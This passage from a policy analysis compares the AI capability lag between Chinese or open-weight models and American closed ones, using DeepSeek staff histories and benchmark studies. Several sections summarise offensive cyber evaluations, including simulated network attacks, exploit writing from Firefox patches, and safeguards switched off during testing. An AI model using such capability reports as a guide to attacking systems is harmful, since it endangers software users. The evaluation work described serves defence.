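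Open models have made it less important to guard closed ones only if the open models are good at more than the tests their developers publish. CAISI's results give some reason to doubt this in programming and security, but hardly any in mathematics and science.

### Where DeepSeek's staff trained

Zegart and Johnston, in their study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, traced where the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five main papers had studied or worked. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, and found records for 201. Of these, 197 had been at a Chinese institution at some point, including 111 (55 percent of the 201) who had never been at an institution elsewhere. Only 49 had ever been at an American institution, 31 of them for a single year. In early 2025, 15 of the 201 were listed at American institutions.

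The paper also questions the idea that DeepSeek succeeded with unknown beginners. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the team behind OpenAI's o1, but scored slightly higher on a measure that rewards steady output. Thirty-one people had worked on all five DeepSeek papers. Of the 28 whose careers are known, half had spent time outside China, including eight in the United States.

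The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added the papers on V3.2 and V4, bringing the number of authors to 356. The share with purely Chinese careers was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 percent had ended up in China, and people who had stayed longer in the United States were no less likely to return to China.

Some of the data look unreliable. The American affiliations in the first study include a children's hospital, several medical centres and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, which are unlikely employers for language model engineers. The database may have merged people who share a name. If so, some authors with a foreign affiliation may never have left China, the true share of purely Chinese careers would be higher, and the citation counts would be too high. The author lists also include support staff. The V3 paper's 197 authors include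 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked in business and compliance.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States can no longer assume that the world's best researchers will come and stay. They recommend that the country compete harder for these researchers and improve science and mathematics teaching in its own schools, and a Stanford HAI policy brief repeats this advice. Their study supports the second recommendation better than the first. It covers only people who worked for one Chinese company, so it was bound to find that most of those who had trained in America went home. Researchers who stayed in America mostly work elsewhere and do not appear in it. The study therefore does not contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that most of the leading Chinese researchers already at American institutions stayed.

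The finding about people who never left China matters more for policy and is less affected by selection. Restrictions on Chinese students could have deprived DeepSeek of some experience, since the authors with American affiliations had more citations than the rest, but the company would still have had most of its staff. Most of the American affiliations on record are universities, and there is no sign in the record that the 31 people on all five papers mostly learned their work inside American frontier labs. If they had, the case for restriction would look much stronger.

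DeepSeek also kept most of its team, as the R1 paper marks only five of its nearly 200 authors as having left the company. A rival could read everything DeepSeek had published, but would have had trouble hiring the team that wrote it. This fits the view that talent is the asset to hold on to, but it does not show that talent mattered more than chips. Evidence for that would be teams of similar skill doing equally well with very different amounts of compute, and DeepSeek's own researchers have been trying to get more compute since R1.

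## How quickly rivals catch up

Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best American models in April 2026 ranged from two months to more than eight. This capability lag, the number of months by which a follower's best model trails the leader's, shows the combined effect of chip controls, secrecy and every other form of protection. Estimates of it depend heavily on the method and tests used.

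### From test scores to months

A lag can be measured from the last date on which the leader's best model was no better than the follower's new one. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, a score of 151.6 on its capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5. American models were therefore no better than K2.6 until Gemini 3 Pro came out, which makes the lag five months. Counting from the release of GPT-5, which K2.6 had overtaken, gives 8.4 months, and assuming that the frontier rose steadily between the two American releases gives 6.8 months.

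The lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so Epoch AI calculates it for each day in a period and reports the average.

Small changes in the scores can greatly change the estimated lag. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6 and OpenAI's o3, released that April, at 146.8. It treated models within one point of each other as equal, so o3 counted as better, and V3.2 was seven and a half months behind when it came out on December 1. By May 2026 Epoch AI had updated the index, and V3.2 scored 146.5 to o3's 147.3, though neither model had changed. Under the same one-point rule, V3.2 now matched the best American models released before GPT-5, and its lag on December 1 was a little under four months.

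All these lags measure how long a follower took to match a level the leader had already reached. Estimating how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level requires a forecast. If the leader has just made an unusually large advance, the measured lag will not reflect it until the follower gets that far.

### Measurements since 2023

Epoch AI has measured how far Chinese models trail American ones and how far open-weight models trail closed ones. These gaps overlap because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its newer results for particular skills. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests. CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro.

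*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML programming test, uses a simpler method. It sets several score thresholds on each of 17 tests and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later.

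| Period or date | Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 (range 4–14) |
| 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
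| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, computer security | About 4 |
| Mid-2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, computer security | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, computer security | 6–7 |

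The seven-month lag in the first row and the three-month lag in the second cover almost the same period. They differ partly because the best open models of 2023 and early 2024 were not Chinese. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out, which raises the Chinese average. In the threshold analysis, leaving out open models from other countries makes the early lag notably longer but hardly changes the results after July 2024.

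Epoch AI's estimates also use different rules for deciding when two models are equal. For the 2026 figure, it recalculated the index many times from random selections of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The differences between the estimates of seven, three and four months therefore mostly reflect changes in method.

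The sources disagree about whether open models are catching up with closed ones or falling further behind. In the threshold analysis, the gap was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. UK AISI found that the lag in computer security has shrunk, from between six and ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 to between four and seven. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on short tasks, but in a long simulated attack it got only as far as one released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of that range. It comes from a security index whose first version, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen tests, most of which involved writing code to exploit known flaws. These studies support a lag of roughly half a year since early 2025, but no clear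 trend.

A half-year lag is large at the present rate of progress. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lyptus Research measured security tasks by how long they take a human expert and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models can complete has also doubled every 5.7 months, so the best open models could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

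Some widely reported figures are gaps in scores and cannot be read as months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models scored 6 percent below US models in June 2026, compared with 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent. A small gap near the top of a test can still reflect a real difference. If one model answers 96 percent of questions correctly and another 93 percent, their scores differ by about 3 percent, but the second makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

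### Public and private tests

Open models appear almost twice as far behind closed ones on tests whose questions are kept private as on public tests. The most likely reason is that developers tune open models to well-known tests, which may also have helped V4-Pro. Developers of closed models can do this too, but they have more paying customers and so more evidence of how their models perform at real work. The WeirdML team suspects the gap is even larger on real-world tasks, but calls this speculation.

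Some of the difference may come from how the tests are run. Several testers run Chinese models through other companies' servers to keep their questions from leaking, and faults on those servers can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which may have raised its scores. Both would make the private gap look too large. The WeirdML team had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which data points to accept, although the team checked its choices and sometimes overruled them. Since the public and private tests follow the same trend over time, the direction is probably more reliable than the exact size of the difference.

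The measured lag also depends on the subject tested. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out. Kimi scored 93 percent on one mathematics competition and GPT-5 scored 92, so a lag based on that test alone would be at most three months. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, Kimi scored 40 percent, below the 47 percent of Claude Opus 4, a model five and a half months older than Kimi.

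Developers choose which results to publicise. In August 2026 Z.AI reported that its new model, GLM-5.3, had beaten the best public American models on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). On Epoch AI's wider set of tests two months later, the same model was six to seven months behind.

### Kimi K3

The sharpest dispute over the size of the American lead followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet, nearly twice the size of V4-Pro. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said America's "commanding lead" was gone. In rankings by the evaluation company Arena, K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest public American models, at building web pages. In Arena's broader text ranking, it had finished ahead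 of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until June, while costing 40 percent less.

K3 also did well in Moonshot's own results, beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tests measured vision or work as an agent, and none covered computer security or very long texts.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calculates K3's lag on two indexes. On one from the company Artificial Analysis, K3 came third, about a month and a half behind. That index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent work and short programming tasks. On Epoch AI's index, which accounts for each test's difficulty, K3 scored about 155.5 in early results, putting it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On FrontierMath, K3 trailed even GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

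SCSP's later scores on the same index were higher for both K3 and Fable 5, but K3 still trailed by about five points.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two governments' institutes, covered only computer security. It found K3 well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. In tests on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest American models did so on about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

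K3's overall security rating is based on a single test because Moonshot's hosting limited what the institutes could run. The institutes also turned off the separate safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. The comparison therefore measures what the models can do, and ordinary users may get less help from the stronger American ones. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

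Observers could disagree about whether K3 had caught up because they cared about different uses. It had caught up for a company that wants cheap web pages, but it was still months behind for a government worried about hacking or advanced mathematics. Axios noted that American labs were preparing newer models that could restore some of their lead.

### What each position predicts

Each of the four positions on what to guard implies something about how the lag should change.

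| Asset that matters most | What the lag should do | What else could cause this |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Widen as the largest training runs outgrow the rival's chip supply | Better-kept secrets, or better defences against distillation |
| Algorithmic insights | Widen while secrets hold, then narrow after a leak | Independent discovery, or publication by a third lab |
| Closed weights | Close suddenly after a theft, then widen as the leader moves on | A strong new model from the rival, or a delayed release by the leader |
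| Talent | Change gradually over the years after people move | Growth in the rival's universities, spending or chip supply |

The roughly steady lag of the past two years does not clearly confirm any of these, since either regular copying or equal growth in effective compute on both sides could explain it. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that the fastest Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. The possible causes he lists include distillation, training aimed at visible tests, the relative ease of following, and his choice of the two fastest labs.

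A shortage of chips could be widening the lag too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the follower starts seven months behind. If the follower's effective compute grows only tenfold a year, the lag increases by 1.8 months a year. That is less than the two-month difference between estimates under Epoch AI's looser and stricter rules, so the increase would take more than a year to become noticeable. If the follower's chip supply stopped growing and only its algorithms improved, threefold a year, the lag would increase by about seven months a year, which current tests should detect.

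DeepSeek falls between these cases. Its training compute grew about threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. With algorithms improving threefold a year, its lag should have grown by about three and a half months a year, from 4.3 months for R1 to a little under nine for V4-Pro. CAISI estimated V4-Pro's lag at eight months. The agreement is suggestive but may be a coincidence, because the two lags come from different tests and DeepSeek was unusually quick to copy a new kind of model with R1. Moonshot's K3 also came much closer to the frontier three months after V4-Pro, despite the company's shortage of chips.

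The pattern of a model's scores can be better evidence of how a rival caught up than the length of the lag. A stolen copy of Fable 5 would match it on everything, including private tests and computer security. K3 matched or beat Fable 5 at web design but fell far behind the leading American models in writing exploits, so it is very unlikely to be such a copy. Its strengths are consistent with training aimed at skills visible in another model's answers, whether Moonshot used those answers or only the same kinds of task. A stolen training method would be much harder to detect from the scores.

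The restrictions of November 2026 will not cleanly separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the American government clamping down on rented chips at the same time as American labs clamp down on distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays at Z.AI and DeepSeek to both. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, people who favour guarding compute and people who blame distillation will both be able to cite that as evidence.

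If the lag grows, differences between companies and skills could help show whether the cause is a loss of rented chips or better defences against distillation. Losing rented chips should most affect companies that relied on them, such as Moonshot, whose insiders told The Business Times to expect longer gaps between releases. It should affect DeepSeek less if Huawei delivers the chips it has promised. Better defences should slow every company that copied, especially in programming and agent work, which they targeted. If the lag grows equally in all skills and mainly at Moonshot, chips are the better explanation.

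### Copies, customers and unreleased models

A test score measures how capable a model is, but not how many copies the developer can run or how fast. K3 was only a few months behind on the tests, but Moonshot's shortage of compute limited how many people could use it. A rival can therefore be five months behind in ability and much further behind in how widely its model is used.

Anyone outside China with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so American controls on China's chips do little to limit the model's use elsewhere. The controls mainly affect how widely China can use it and how much Moonshot earns from it.

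Labs also have models that the public cannot use. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch on April 7. A lag measured from launch dates leaves out those six weeks. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low because leading closed labs do not always release their best models.

A rival can appear to catch up when the leading lab waits longer to release its models. If an American lab holds a model back for two extra months for safety testing, and nothing else changes, the measured lag may fall by up to two months although the rival has learned nothing. In July 2026, scaling01 thought that much of K3's apparent success came from OpenAI and Anthropic delaying their strongest models because of legal uncertainty and the models' dangerous abilities. Outsiders could not check this at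 the time.

Mythos Preview also shows that a forecast lag can be much longer than a measured one. K3's measured lag of about five months does not reflect Mythos Preview, whose estimated score of 161 is well above K3's. By extending recent trends, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would reach 161 in late December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch, and that Chinese models as a group would do so in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. These estimates assume that trends continue in a straight line, which the new chip rule makes less likely.

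### What a lead of a few months is worth

A short lead is most valuable when the leader can use it to do something that lasts. UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models in computer security as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have equally capable open ones. Suppose defenders fix a fifth of the remaining serious flaws each month. About 41 percent of the flaws will remain after four months and 26 percent after six, so two extra months of lead make a real difference. If defenders fix only a twentieth each month, 81 percent will remain after four months and 74 percent after six. In that case, speeding up repairs helps more than lengthening the lead.

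The danger once rivals catch up is already visible. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Firefox's developers had published the corrected code, which showed where the flaws were. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. UK AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

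A company selling AI will lose a lead of a few months unless it renews it with every generation of models. Customers who need the best model will pay more for it, but many will accept a slightly weaker one that costs 40 percent less and runs on their own computers. For an army that takes two years to adopt new software, a five-month lead over a rival's models may matter less than which side adopts them faster.

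A lag of the same number of months would be a larger gap in ability if AI began to speed up its own development. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, a follower seven months behind has about a fifth of the leader's. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at seven months, the follower would have only about a twenty-fourth. A government could then see a steady lag on Epoch AI's chart while the difference in ability grew several times larger. A leader that expects this has a reason to protect even a short lead, provided it can keep the lag from shrinking as AI speeds up its rival's development too.
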